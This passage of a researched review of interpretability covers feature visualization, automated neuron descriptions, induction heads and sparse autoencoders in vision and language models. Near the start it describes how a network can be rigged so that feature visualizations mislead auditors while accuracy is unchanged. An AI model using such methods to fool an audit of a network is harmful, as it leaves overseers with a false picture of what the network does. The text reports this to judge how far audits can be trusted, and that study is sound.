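A second method, which needs no classifier, adds filters that stay inactive on natural images and respond only at the extreme activations that feature visualization reaches. In ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

#### An unmodified InceptionV1

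Nobody had rigged the network that the circuits team studied, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary copy. They took the visualization for each class in the last layer, ran it through the network, and compared the activity in every layer with the activity produced by photographs. If S is the similarity between two patterns of activity, their score is:

score = (S(visualization, same class) − S(different classes)) / (S(same class) − S(different classes))

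The last two terms compare photographs with other photographs. A score of 1 means that a visualization of a cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of pizza do. Scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

This is good evidence that visualizations of a class excite its unit by an unusual route. It is weaker evidence about curve detectors, because the test covers only the last layer, and a neuron in mixed3b has far fewer layers before it in which the routes can diverge. The team also checked curve detectors with photographs and drawings, which don't have this problem.

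Geirhos and colleagues then proved a more general limit. Suppose you know only which image gives a neuron its highest output, 1, and which gives its lowest, 0. Its output on any other image could be close to either, so your safest guess is 0.5. That guess could be wrong by almost 0.5, and you can't use the two images to make a safer one. Knowing that the function is a trained neural network doesn't remove the problem. Among the types of function they considered, you can use the images to guarantee accurate predictions only for very simple ones, such as a constant or a straight line with a single input.

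The proof concerns what visualizations can guarantee, so it doesn't show that they usually mislead. It assumes that the pictures are the only evidence, whereas the circuits team also read the weights. This defence works only if someone traces the weights into the rigged neuron, where they would find a classifier that separates photographs from synthetic images, which should raise suspicion.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization isn't reliable for auditing a network that someone else trained. They recommend using it to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods. The curve study largely worked this way. Combining feature visualization with dataset examples may not be enough in an audit, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too.

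### The demand for falsifiable claims

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who had led the 2018 experiments on silencing channels, made a broader criticism in October 2020, seven months after *Zoom In*. They argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition, and they listed Olah's articles among work that makes claims "based solely on visualization or qualitative properties".

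They worried that an attractive picture makes people feel they understand a neuron even if the picture is inaccurate. In one of their examples, from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to random noise, but the "optimal" image for it could be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that excites it in practice. They also warned that researchers who inspect pictures by eye may choose the examples that suit them, and complained that few studies tested explanations on people. Borowski and colleagues posted their experiment the same month.

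Leavitt and Morcos illustrated what they wanted by improving a weak hypothesis step by step. The first version is that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, which nobody can test. A better one predicts that such neurons exist, but finding them wouldn't show that they matter. The strongest version predicts that silencing neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. The rival prediction is that if the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, silencing activity along a curve direction should do more damage than silencing single neurons.

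In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, but they preferred the standards of natural science, in which researchers make claims about a particular network and try to prove them wrong. They called circuits "very much falsifiable" because researchers can test an explanation by editing the weights. They also pointed out that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result. In his June 2020 talk, Olah asked, "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" In answer, he cited the deleted head-and-neck detector and the handwritten curve circuit.

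The curve study used blind labels and several kinds of evidence from the weights as well as visualization, so the charge of relying solely on visualization is unfair to it. The charge is much fairer for the many neurons that the team classified quickly. Even the curve study lacks the test that Leavitt and Morcos proposed, which would show whether the network needs its curve detectors to recognize round things. The experiment that deleted a dog detector comes closer to that test.

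*Zoom In* favoured natural science over user studies, which also had a drawback. The team's methods provide deep evidence about a few neurons, whereas the experiments with crowd workers provide shallow evidence about hundreds of randomly chosen ones. Measuring how often the team's quick descriptions are right would require something in between, such as blind labelling of a random sample.

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), mechanistic research now comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than the work they criticized, and its hypotheses range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper also says that using mechanistic explanations to fix a network would still require a stable unit to edit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success.

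### From fixed lists to free descriptions

Repeating the curve study for thousands of neurons would take far too long, so researchers tried to automate the first step, naming what each neuron detects. For Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues measured the match between a neuron and a marked concept as:

overlap = area where both are present / area where either is present

This measure goes wrong when the right concept isn't on the list. Suppose a neuron fires exactly on whiskers, and whiskers make up 5% of the marked area of cats. If the list has "cat" but not "whiskers", the overlap with "cat" is 0.05, which may still be the best match available. The circuits team saw this kind of mistake with 3b:372, the whisker detector that Network Dissection called a cat detector. Other neurons in mixed3b looked to the team like detectors for curves, eyes or boundaries, but Network Dissection weakly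 matched them to something else, often a whole object that such an early layer was unlikely to detect.

These errors matter more in a circuit diagram than in statistics about whole layers. Labeling a whisker neuron "cat" in a diagram would give a false account of how the network recognizes cats.

MILAN, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced, replaced the list with free text. Its training data contains over 50,000 descriptions by people who looked at the 15 images that most activated a neuron, with everything masked except the regions where it fired. *CoSy* (2024) explains that MILAN chooses the description with the highest weighted mutual information, which amounts to:

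score = log p(description, given the regions) − λ log p(description)

The second term penalizes descriptions that are common in general. Without it, a vague phrase such as "parts of objects" could score highest for almost any neuron. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A random selection of MILAN's output shows both good and poor matches:

| Person's description | MILAN's description |
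| --- | --- |
| noses | dog noses |
| hands of a person | human hands |
| horizontal lines | diagonal lines |
| green animals and plants | grass |
| heads and balloons | faces of things |

"Horizontal" and "diagonal" can't both be right, and orientation is most of the meaning for a curve or line detector. The human description may be the wrong one, because both descriptions rely on the images that activate the neuron most. *DeViL* (2023) introduced a rival system and compared the wording of machine and human descriptions. The average similarity was 0.362 for MILAN and 0.382 for the new system. These scores measure agreement with people's impressions, so a program that repeated people's mistakes could get a perfect score.

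*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids human descriptions altogether by using CLIP. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each image in a collection matches each concept in a list of words.
2. The program records the neuron's average activation on each image.
3. It chooses the concept whose scores across the images are most similar to the neuron's activations.

If a neuron's activations on three photographs are 9, 8 and 0, a concept that CLIP scores high, high and low on those photographs is a better label than one it scores high, low and high. The list of candidate concepts can be very long because nobody has to annotate any images. But CLIP's errors carry over to the labels, so a photograph of the word "dog" could count as evidence that a neuron detects dogs.

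### Agents that run experiments

Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all work from a fixed set of images. MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a language-model agent that can design its own tests. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), it can look at the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images and edit existing ones before it writes a description.

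An agent that edits images and checks how a neuron responds works much more like the circuits team did. For 4b:409, it could remove the snout from a photograph of a dog, then scramble the face while keeping the fur, and see which change stops the neuron from firing. These edits would help distinguish between explanations that fit the dataset examples equally well.

Researchers were still using MAIA in October 2026. The version in *AnyBottle* (2026) labels visual concepts, including SAE features. The agent is instructed to write short Python experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and to revise its hypotheses after each result. When confident, it gives a description and a short label. After 25 rounds, the program prompts it to conclude.

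*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduced SAIA, which extends MAIA's design. SAIA can reuse results from earlier experiments and request written descriptions of the regions where a unit fires. It can also run on newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas the original MAIA used an early version of GPT-4 with vision.

The agent in *AnyBottle* can run the neuron on any image but has no tool for reading the neuron's weights. It could therefore identify a neuron as a curve detector without showing how the network builds a curve from edges. It automates the first step of Olah's plan, understanding the neurons, but not the second.

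### How well the descriptions predict behaviour

Researchers test automated descriptions in different ways, so there is no single accuracy figure for them. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses three measures. The first is how strongly images generated from the label activate the neuron. The second, called AUC, is the chance that one of these images activates the neuron more than a random photograph does, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third is the correlation between the neuron's activations on a set of new photographs and CLIP's scores for how well the label fits them.

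A made-up example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a neuron switches on for any dog, and a collection of 100 photographs contains ten dogs, one of which is a husky. The table compares two labels, assuming that the generated images and CLIP's judgements are perfect. It also includes F1, another common measure, which combines the share of labelled photographs that activate the neuron with the share of activating photographs that the label covers:

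| Label | AUC | Correlation | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Dog | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

AUC can't distinguish the two labels, because pictures of huskies activate the neuron, even though "husky" fits only one of the ten photographs that activate it. So a high AUC shows that the label describes something the neuron responds to, but not that it describes everything the neuron responds to.

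That affects how to read the results for *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to refine its labels over several rounds. In a set of examples from ResNet-50 and DINOv3, its labels have AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. CLIP-Dissect's labels for neurons in the same set range from 0.63 for "rental" to 0.99 for "fountains". LINE's labels clearly name things that excite these neurons, but some, such as "king penguin", could be too narrow in the same way as "husky". These are also selected examples, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

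*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) found that labels improved when the program also saw contrasting examples. Borowski and colleagues had similarly found that people did better when they saw images from both ends of a neuron's range. However, the 2026 experiments used the 200 units with the highest average activation in each network, and these may not be typical.

Other systems use a language model to predict responses from a description. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a captioning program describes patches of images. A language model takes the captions and a feature's activations, on a scale from 0 to 10, and proposes an explanation. It then simulates the activations from that explanation. This tests weak responses as well as strong ones, but the explainer receives only the captions, not the images. One caption describes a "green, grassy field" with a mix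 of short and long blades. If the feature responded to a particular angle between the blades, the explainer could not detect this from the caption.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) had a model write one sentence about each feature from up to five strongly activating samples, then distinguish other activating samples from random ones. Adding heatmaps of the network's attention to the model's input typically raised F1 by about 0.2 in early results. Many errors in automated descriptions may therefore come from not knowing which part of an image matters. The circuits team traced each response of 3b:379 back to the previous layer for the same reason.

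The highest success rates come from animal neurons. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Tolias, Sanborn and Karantzas (2026) automatically described neurons in two visual areas of macaque monkeys, V1 and V4, using "digital twins", models that predict each neuron's responses. They produced one description of what activates each neuron and one of what suppresses it, then generated images from both. In V4, images from the activating descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and images from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile.

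Tolias and colleagues also found that translating a neuron's preferences into words loses information and weakens the agreement with neural activity, but turning the words back into images recovers that agreement. So a short description can be enough to control a neuron, at least at the extremes. As in the easy version of the test with people, this doesn't show that the description predicts the responses in between.

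## The move to language models, 2020 to 2024

The work on InceptionV1 ended without an announcement, and Distill's index page for the Circuits series still reads "Expect more articles on this topic". The series ran from March 2020 to April 2021, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for interpretability research. The last two articles dealt with structures larger than single neurons. One showed that when a layer has parallel branches, as InceptionV1's modules do, the neurons form coherent groups. The other investigated why the weights in the final layer of common vision models form horizontal bands.

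Olah led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, then left and helped found Anthropic with some of his colleagues. A year later, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues began to reverse engineer language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a project that Olah led.

On July 2, 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite. The four people who drafted the notice, including Olah and Cammarata, cited burnout among the volunteer editors and the conflict between mentoring authors and deciding whether to accept their work. Editors had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single early article. None of the reasons they gave concerned interpretability, and they let existing series continue. The last Circuits article had come out about three months earlier, so the hiatus probably didn't end the series. It did change where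 the next project appeared. The Transformer Circuits Thread explains that the team would previously have submitted its work to Distill but now made its own website.

### Why the work moved

Olah's stated reasons were about safety. In his 2021 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that ever larger models were practically inevitable, that they were probably the greatest source of risk from AI, and that they differed in kind from small ones. For example, some large language models answered the same question correctly or incorrectly depending on how it was worded. Smaller models couldn't show this problem because they struggled to produce anything coherent. Olah estimated that safety researchers without close access to the newest models worked one to three years behind and called playing catch-up "a losing game".

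This argument favours studying large models of any kind, but Olah was worried about the gap between the circuits researchers understood and language models. He put the largest carefully understood circuit at 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions, more than two million times as many. He also listed progress on language models among the directions that might have the most impact. Elhage and colleagues add that people were using these models increasingly widely, and that developers were still discovering capabilities, some harmful, years after training. The growing importance of language models is therefore a documented reason for the move.

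Publications also show who moved to the language model work, but the effect on the vision work is an inference. Of the nine people credited on Distill's index page, only Olah co-wrote the 2021 transformer paper, which has 25 authors. Cammarata, Goh and Voss appear in its acknowledgements. Shan Carter, another of the nine, had joined Anthropic's interpretability team by January 2024, when he co-wrote a note on its priorities in *Circuits Updates* (2024). So the new project began with Olah, who had led the InceptionV1 team, but without most of the others who had learned to interpret the network.

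Five of the nine Circuits articles came out after Olah left OpenAI, probably because much of the work was already done. His departure doesn't fully explain why the project was never finished, because colleagues who stayed could have continued it but also turned to language models. Cammarata and Goh, for example, co-wrote the OpenAI study *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the older model GPT-2.

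The structure of transformers also turned out to suit exact analysis, but this probably explains the new project's early progress better than it explains the decision to start it. Elhage and colleagues say they developed their framework over the year before publication, when they were already studying language models. When the interviewer asked whether circuits research would work on such models, Olah said it was hard to know before really trying, though he saw no fundamental obstacle.

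Polysemantic neurons are the least well-supported explanation for the move. Olah had listed them in 2020 as a barrier to fully understanding a network, and he told 80,000 Hours that they made him much less confident that he had understood everything about a circuit. But he said he was more afraid that the method wouldn't scale, and he didn't give polysemantic neurons as a reason for leaving vision. He didn't know whether they would become rarer in very large models. He may have hoped so, because he thought features often became clearer as models improved. If that hope influenced the move, it was mistaken, because neurons in language models proved harder to interpret than those in InceptionV1.

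### What carried over

The goal stayed the same. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 prompt for researchers seeking grants from Open Philanthropy, Olah asked for work towards turning trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated.

The team also kept the idea of features connected by weights and the practice of starting small, but this time it started much smaller. InceptionV1 had won a competition, whereas the new project began with toy language models that had no practical use.

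A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The ones discussed here are transformers, like the later versions of CLIP's image encoder, but they keep a list of numbers for each token instead of each image patch. Researchers call these lists the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its result back. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers contain neurons much like those in InceptionV1 and work on each token separately. At the end, the model turns each token's list into a score for every token that might come next.

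GPT-3, a large language model of the time, has 96 layers, which alternate attention blocks with MLP blocks. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers and studied transformers with at most two attention layers. For one head, the output at token i is:

output (i) = Σ A(i, j) × W_O W_V x(j)

Here x(j) is the list of numbers for an earlier token j, or for token i itself, and the sum covers all of these. A(i, j) is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The weight tables W_V and W_O determine what the head copies. Two other tables, W_Q and W_K, determine the shares:

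A(i, j) = softmax of x(i)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x(j)

Softmax turns the attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, just as CLIP turns similarities into probabilities. Each head has two parts that researchers can study separately. One determines which tokens the head copies information from, and the other determines what effect that information has.

Because every head adds its result to the residual stream, a researcher can multiply out the whole model and get a sum of separate paths. With one attention layer, the scores for the token after token i are:

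scores = W_U W_E t(i) + Σ A(i, j) × W_U W_O W_V W_E t(j)

The sum now covers every head as well as every token j. W_E turns a token t into a list of numbers, and W_U turns a list into scores. The first part depends only on the current token and helps predict common pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama", while the heads add the rest.

The circuits team had used the same method on InceptionV1 when it multiplied weights through a bottleneck, but the result was an approximation because it ignored a ReLU. In these transformers the result is exact once the attention shares are fixed, apart from some details that Elhage and colleagues left out for simplicity. The expanded weights also start and end at tokens, which already have names, so researchers don't have to guess from a picture what the weights connect.

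| In InceptionV1 | In a small attention-only transformer |
| --- | --- |
| Neurons detect features | Heads move information between tokens |
| Feature visualizations serve as names | Tokens are their own names |
| Expanded weights ignore a ReLU | Expanded weights are exact for fixed attention |
| Each pair of neurons has one weight per position | Each pair of tokens has one weight per head |

The last row reflects a close mathematical connection between attention and convolution. A head that always attends to the previous token does the same job as one position in a convolutional filter. For other heads, the position depends on the text, as when a head attends to the most recent verb. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe attention as a generalization of convolution.

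An exact table of weights can still be too large to understand. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded table for a single head's effect on the scores has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues concluded that no one could hold such a model in mind without a better way to summarize it. They did find that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copy, making a token more likely to appear again.

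Studying the weights also explained an odd kind of mistake. Suppose one head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely. One of its tables links "keep" with "in" and "at", and the other links "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Nothing in the head ties "in" to "mind" rather than to "bay", so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the weights, though they didn't measure how much the errors hurt the model's predictions.

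### Induction heads

The first major success was a circuit that continues repeated sequences. It needs two attention layers:

1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the token after it.
2. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, searches for an earlier token whose predecessor matches the current token.
3. It attends to that earlier token and makes it more likely to come next.

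Suppose a model splits the name "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and has just reached the second "D" in this text:

| Position | Token | Predecessor, as recorded by the first head | Is the predecessor "D"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mr | none | No |
| 2 | D | Mr | No |
| 3 | urs | D | Yes |
| 4 | ley | urs | No |
| 5 | and | ley | No |
| 6 | Mrs | and | No |
| 7 | D | Mrs | No |

The induction head at position 7 attends to position 3 and raises the score of "urs". At the next step it can do the same for "ley". This works even for a name that never appeared in training, because the circuit depends on repetition and not on the meaning of the tokens.

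Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about language are useless on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the tokens that the explanation predicted. Like the test of curve detectors on drawn curves, this test removed the usual context and kept only the property that supposedly matters.

They also checked the weights. If the explanation is right, an induction head's first part should match tokens with themselves, and its second part should raise the score of whichever token it copies. Both properties concern tables that tend to map a group of tokens back onto itself. Elhage and colleagues looked for this using eigenvectors, which are directions v that a table M only rescales:

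M v = λ v

When λ is positive, the tokens in v reinforce their own scores. The induction heads had unusually positive values of λ in both parts. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that this measure is imperfect, because a table can have only positive values and still lower the scores of some tokens it copies.

The induction head's attention shows that the head found the right token but not how, because the necessary information comes from a different head in the layer below.

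Elhage and colleagues later found a software bug in their measurement of how heads influence one another. The corrected diagram kept the main connection but showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The researchers had missed this part of the circuit even though the model had only two layers and they had studied the circuit closely.

Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that his group had reverse engineered some simple circuits related to "meta-learning in language models", and that doing so seemed quite easy. He probably meant induction heads or something close to them, since they help a model adapt to the text it is reading, which is called in-context learning. Elhage and colleagues also found many induction heads in large models, built from the same kind of connection as in small ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022)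 then reported that these heads form during a short phase early in training, just as in-context learning improves sharply. The evidence that they cause the improvement was much stronger in small models than in large ones.

By early 2023, several other groups had reproduced the general results, which makes induction heads good evidence for the universality claim. Studying induction heads also produced results on large language models sooner than a neuron-by-neuron approach could have. But they explain only one behaviour, and an auditor who understood every induction head would still know little about the rest of the model.

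### The trouble with MLP neurons

Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers, the part of the transformer that most resembles InceptionV1. These layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so researchers who ignore them can understand less than a third of the model.

Multiplying out the weights does not work for MLP layers because their neurons apply a non-linear function called GeLU, a smoother version of ReLU. Researchers instead have to work out what each neuron represents, how the model computes it and how later layers use it, as they did with InceptionV1.

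There were reasons to expect this to work. GeLU, like ReLU, should encourage features to line up with neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so fewer features should have to share a neuron. Information can also bypass the layer through the residual stream.

The team struggled even to form hypotheses about most neurons. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a 2023 note added to the paper, Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers its biggest weakness. He was relieved that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* had also found typical neurons in language models to be polysemantic, because it meant his team wasn't alone.

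Polysemantic neurons were a more urgent problem in language models than they had been in vision models. In InceptionV1, a researcher who found one could usually study an interpretable neuron instead, and the team had explained most of early vision that way. In a language model, polysemantic neurons kept researchers from interpreting most of the network.

The residual stream couldn't replace neurons as a unit of study. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the preceding MLP layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so their outputs have to share dimensions. Researchers could also rotate the stream, and every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect any single dimension to mean something on its own.

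The team suspected superposition and began to study it directly in 2022, starting with the small models in *Toy Models of Superposition*. *Softmax Linear Units* (2022) describes an attempt to prevent superposition by replacing the activation function in the MLP layers. The change made more neurons readable, but the researchers found signs that it had made some features clearer by hiding others more deeply. Late that year, Lee Sharkey and colleagues published an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to extract features from superposition after training.

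### Sparse autoencoders on language models

Anthropic's first large study of this method was *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. They again used a toy model, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail.

Many of the features had a clear subject that no single neuron represented, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. To compare features with neurons, one of the researchers scored samples of both without knowing which was which. Scores ran from 0 to 14, with higher scores for a confident, specific explanation that fitted the examples. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

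To measure what the SAE left out, the researchers also replaced the layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and checked how well the model still predicted text. The reconstruction kept 79% of the benefit the layer provides. This was a more lenient version of the test a LessWrong reader had proposed for InceptionV1, because the reconstruction used all the features, not only the ones people understood.

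*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) moved from the toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial one. The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and these active features together accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the stream.

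One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had trained only on text. It resembles CLIP's Spider-Man neuron, but it is a direction in the residual stream rather than a neuron. When the researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but it shows little about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

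The study also showed that the list of features was far from complete. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated in the researchers' tests, so it had far fewer working features than its size suggests. The researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. For an audit, these missing features are a more serious problem than the unexplained variation, because they show that the model can contain specific knowledge that the list lacks.

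Both studies mostly examined what features respond to and how they affect the output. Neither traced how a deep model builds its features layer by layer, as the circuits team had done for curves.

### The case for staying with vision

The move left unanswered Olah's 2020 challenge to fully understand a single network. Much of the case for staying with InceptionV1 comes from the circuits team's own statements. Distill's index page describes the network's 10,000 or so neurons as "still on a scale that a group effort could attack". Convolution also makes the network easier to study, because it arranges the weights between two neurons in a small grid that a person can read at a glance. Elhage and colleagues say the original project benefited greatly from this.

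InceptionV1 was also cheap to study. Olah noted in his interview that many academic labs had only a few GPUs, the chips used to train and run large models, but that many interpretability researchers can study one model after someone else has paid to train it. OpenAI had already published pictures of InceptionV1's neurons on a public website called Microscope, so every researcher could look up the same neuron.

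If superposition was the main obstacle in both kinds of network, InceptionV1 would have been a sensible place to look for a remedy. Researchers could have checked a new method against neurons they already understood well, such as the curve detectors. In language models, they had no such reference for most new features. The team might have reached SAEs sooner by working on InceptionV1, although nobody can know that.

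Olah told 80,000 Hours that he studied circuits partly to show that it is possible to understand a neural network at all, so that society would invest in doing so at scale. A complete explanation of one network would have shown this better than explanations of a few families of neurons.

Even a perfect explanation of InceptionV1 couldn't have shown whether a language model misleads its users, since an image classifier has no comparable behavior to examine. Olah's argument for moving to language models is convincing if the goal is to make the most capable models safer, but much weaker if the goal is to find out whether people can completely understand a narrow system. InceptionV1 was the team's best-prepared test case for that second goal, and they left it with more than half of the later layers unexplained.

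Other groups kept working on vision models, mostly on narrower questions. Hamblin and colleagues measured which connections a neuron needs, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people can predict neurons, and Gandelsman and colleagues studied CLIP's attention heads. None of these projects was an attempt to finish the neuron-by-neuron account of InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* returned to that account in 2024 with sparse autoencoders, which had worked on language models.

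## Sparse autoencoders applied to InceptionV1 and later vision models

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the five layers of early vision that the circuits team had classified in 2020, which let her compare the results with neurons that people already understood. She first corrected the copy of InceptionV1 in the software she used, because slight differences from the original changed its behaviour significantly.

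She sampled the network's activity at ten positions in each ImageNet training image and trained for about 500 passes through the data, or 5 billion samples. Most positions show backgrounds that barely activate the network, so she sampled positions with strong activity more often. To save computation, she covered only one branch each of mixed3a and mixed3b. The feature counts below follow from the widths she chose:

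| Layer | Neurons covered | SAE width | Features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv2d0 | All 64 | 2× | 128 |
| conv2d1 | All 64 | 4× | 256 |
| conv2d2 | All 192 | 4× | 768 |
| mixed3a | 128 of 256 (3×3 branch) | 8× | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 (5×5 branch) | 8× | 768 |

The SAEs covered 544 of the 1,056 neurons in early vision. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within one branch, but when she later trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, many features seemed to spread across several branches. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, and others had almost none there. The features she had found were still valid, but her original SAEs must have missed others. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so the omission probably affects them least.

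### What the features added to the neurons

Some features were interpretable even though no single neuron matched them. For example, the circuits team could not classify neuron 44 in conv2d1, but the SAE broke it down into features for brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE separated these two functions, with one feature detecting boundaries in general and another detecting boundaries with fur. Gorton checked features on photographs from ten levels of activation, so these descriptions don't rest only on the strongest responses.

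She tested the curve detectors with drawn curves, as the circuits team had done. Some SAE features closely matched the known neurons, as expected, since a neuron that already has one clear meaning doesn't need to be broken down further. Other features responded to orientations between those the neurons detect. The circuits team had noticed these gaps but couldn't see the detectors that fill them, because each one is a combination of neurons. Studying neurons individually had therefore missed some features even in the best-studied part of InceptionV1.

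Gorton also examined 3b:359, a "double curve" neuron. It split mainly into three features, one for each of its two orientations and another double curve feature. She suspected that the third was an SAE error. If so, a higher sparsity penalty should weaken it, because representing each curve with its own feature requires less total activation.

She trained two more SAEs with higher penalties, which weakened the double curve feature and strengthened the other two. This supports her suspicion and suggests that the layer's activity differs between the two orientations, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that difference. Researchers could test this by checking whether any neuron in mixed4a takes input from one orientation without the other.

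Gorton describes the paper as a very early report. It offers examples that she thinks represent a general trend, but she doesn't try to demonstrate the trend systematically. The paper doesn't report reconstruction error, the share of features that people can interpret, or how well InceptionV1 classifies images when SAE features replace its neurons. It therefore gives no basis for updating Olah's 2020 estimate that the team understood about 80% of early vision.

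### Finding feature families automatically

The circuits team made the curve circuit much easier to understand by treating its parts as rotated copies, but it had to find each family of copies by hand. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated this search. A crosscoder is a variant of an SAE that uses one set of features to reconstruct activity from several sources, such as different layers. Gorton's sources were 32 versions of the same image, 16 rotated in steps of 22.5 degrees and their 16 mirror images.

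The crosscoder receives the activity of mixed3b's 480 neurons at one position in the original image. From this it predicts their activity at the corresponding position in all 32 versions, a total of 15,360 numbers. Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of weights that describe how the layer's activity changes as the image turns. To compare two features, Gorton reordered the blocks of one as if rotating or flipping it, and kept the best match:

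similarity (i, j) = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g · fⱼ)

Here fᵢ and fⱼ are the features' weights, g is one of the 32 transformations, and cos is cosine similarity. Two detectors for the same curve in different orientations should score close to 1.

When Gorton plotted the features by this measure, they formed clusters that largely matched the families the team had proposed in 2020. An ordinary SAE's features formed less distinct clusters, but the comparison gives the crosscoder an advantage because only its measure is designed to ignore orientation. Gorton also judged the clusters by eye.

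The blocks also show each feature's symmetry. A curve detector's blocks matched only after a full turn, and a line detector's matched after half a turn. Both results are expected from the known symmetry of these shapes, so they mostly confirm that the method works. The paper doesn't examine the weights between families, which the team needed to explain how the network computes a curve.

### InceptionV1's later layers

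The circuits team had explained less than half of the later layers, where polysemantic neurons are more common. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE on each layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each SAE was trained on about a billion samples and kept 32 features active at a time. With 16 features per neuron, the five SAEs have about 46,000 features in total, although some may never activate. That is several times the number of neurons in the whole network, so classifying them all by hand would take much longer than the circuits team's original plan.

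Bozoukov looked at how features divide among the branches but did not attempt a full classification. In mixed4d, many animal-part features have roughly 40 to 60% of their weight in the 5×5 branch, while colour features rely more on the 1×1 branch. The 5×5 branch of mixed4b mostly handles animals in particular poses or positions, and in mixed4d and mixed4e it handles particular species.

One circuit resembles the team's dog-head circuit. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which leads to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Bozoukov found these links by removing the activity most closely related to a feature, locating the activity in the next layer that changed most, and matching it to another feature. This is causal evidence that the features are connected, but it doesn't explain how the weights combine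 the left-facing and right-facing features. The paper also doesn't report how large the effects are.

Bozoukov adds that in a 2024 blog post, Gorton reported finding interpretable features and a small circuit in mixed5b, InceptionV1's last module. SAEs have therefore produced interpretable features from the first layer to the last, but most of these are selected examples.

### Separate curve detectors or one continuous range

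A larger SAE might find still more curve detectors, which makes it doubtful that each one is a separate feature. Orientation varies continuously, so the network might represent it as a position on a ring, with each detector responding to one stretch of the ring. Researchers call a continuous shape like this a manifold.

A simplified layer could store the orientation θ of a curve as two numbers:

h = (cos θ, sin θ)

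A detector for orientation φ could then calculate:

response = max(0, cos(θ − φ) − 0.8)

For a curve at 18 degrees, detectors at 0 and 36 degrees both respond with about 0.15. Adding a detector at 18 degrees would give a response of 0.2 and appear to fill a gap. Someone could add a detector for every degree, 360 in total, but the layer would still store only two numbers.

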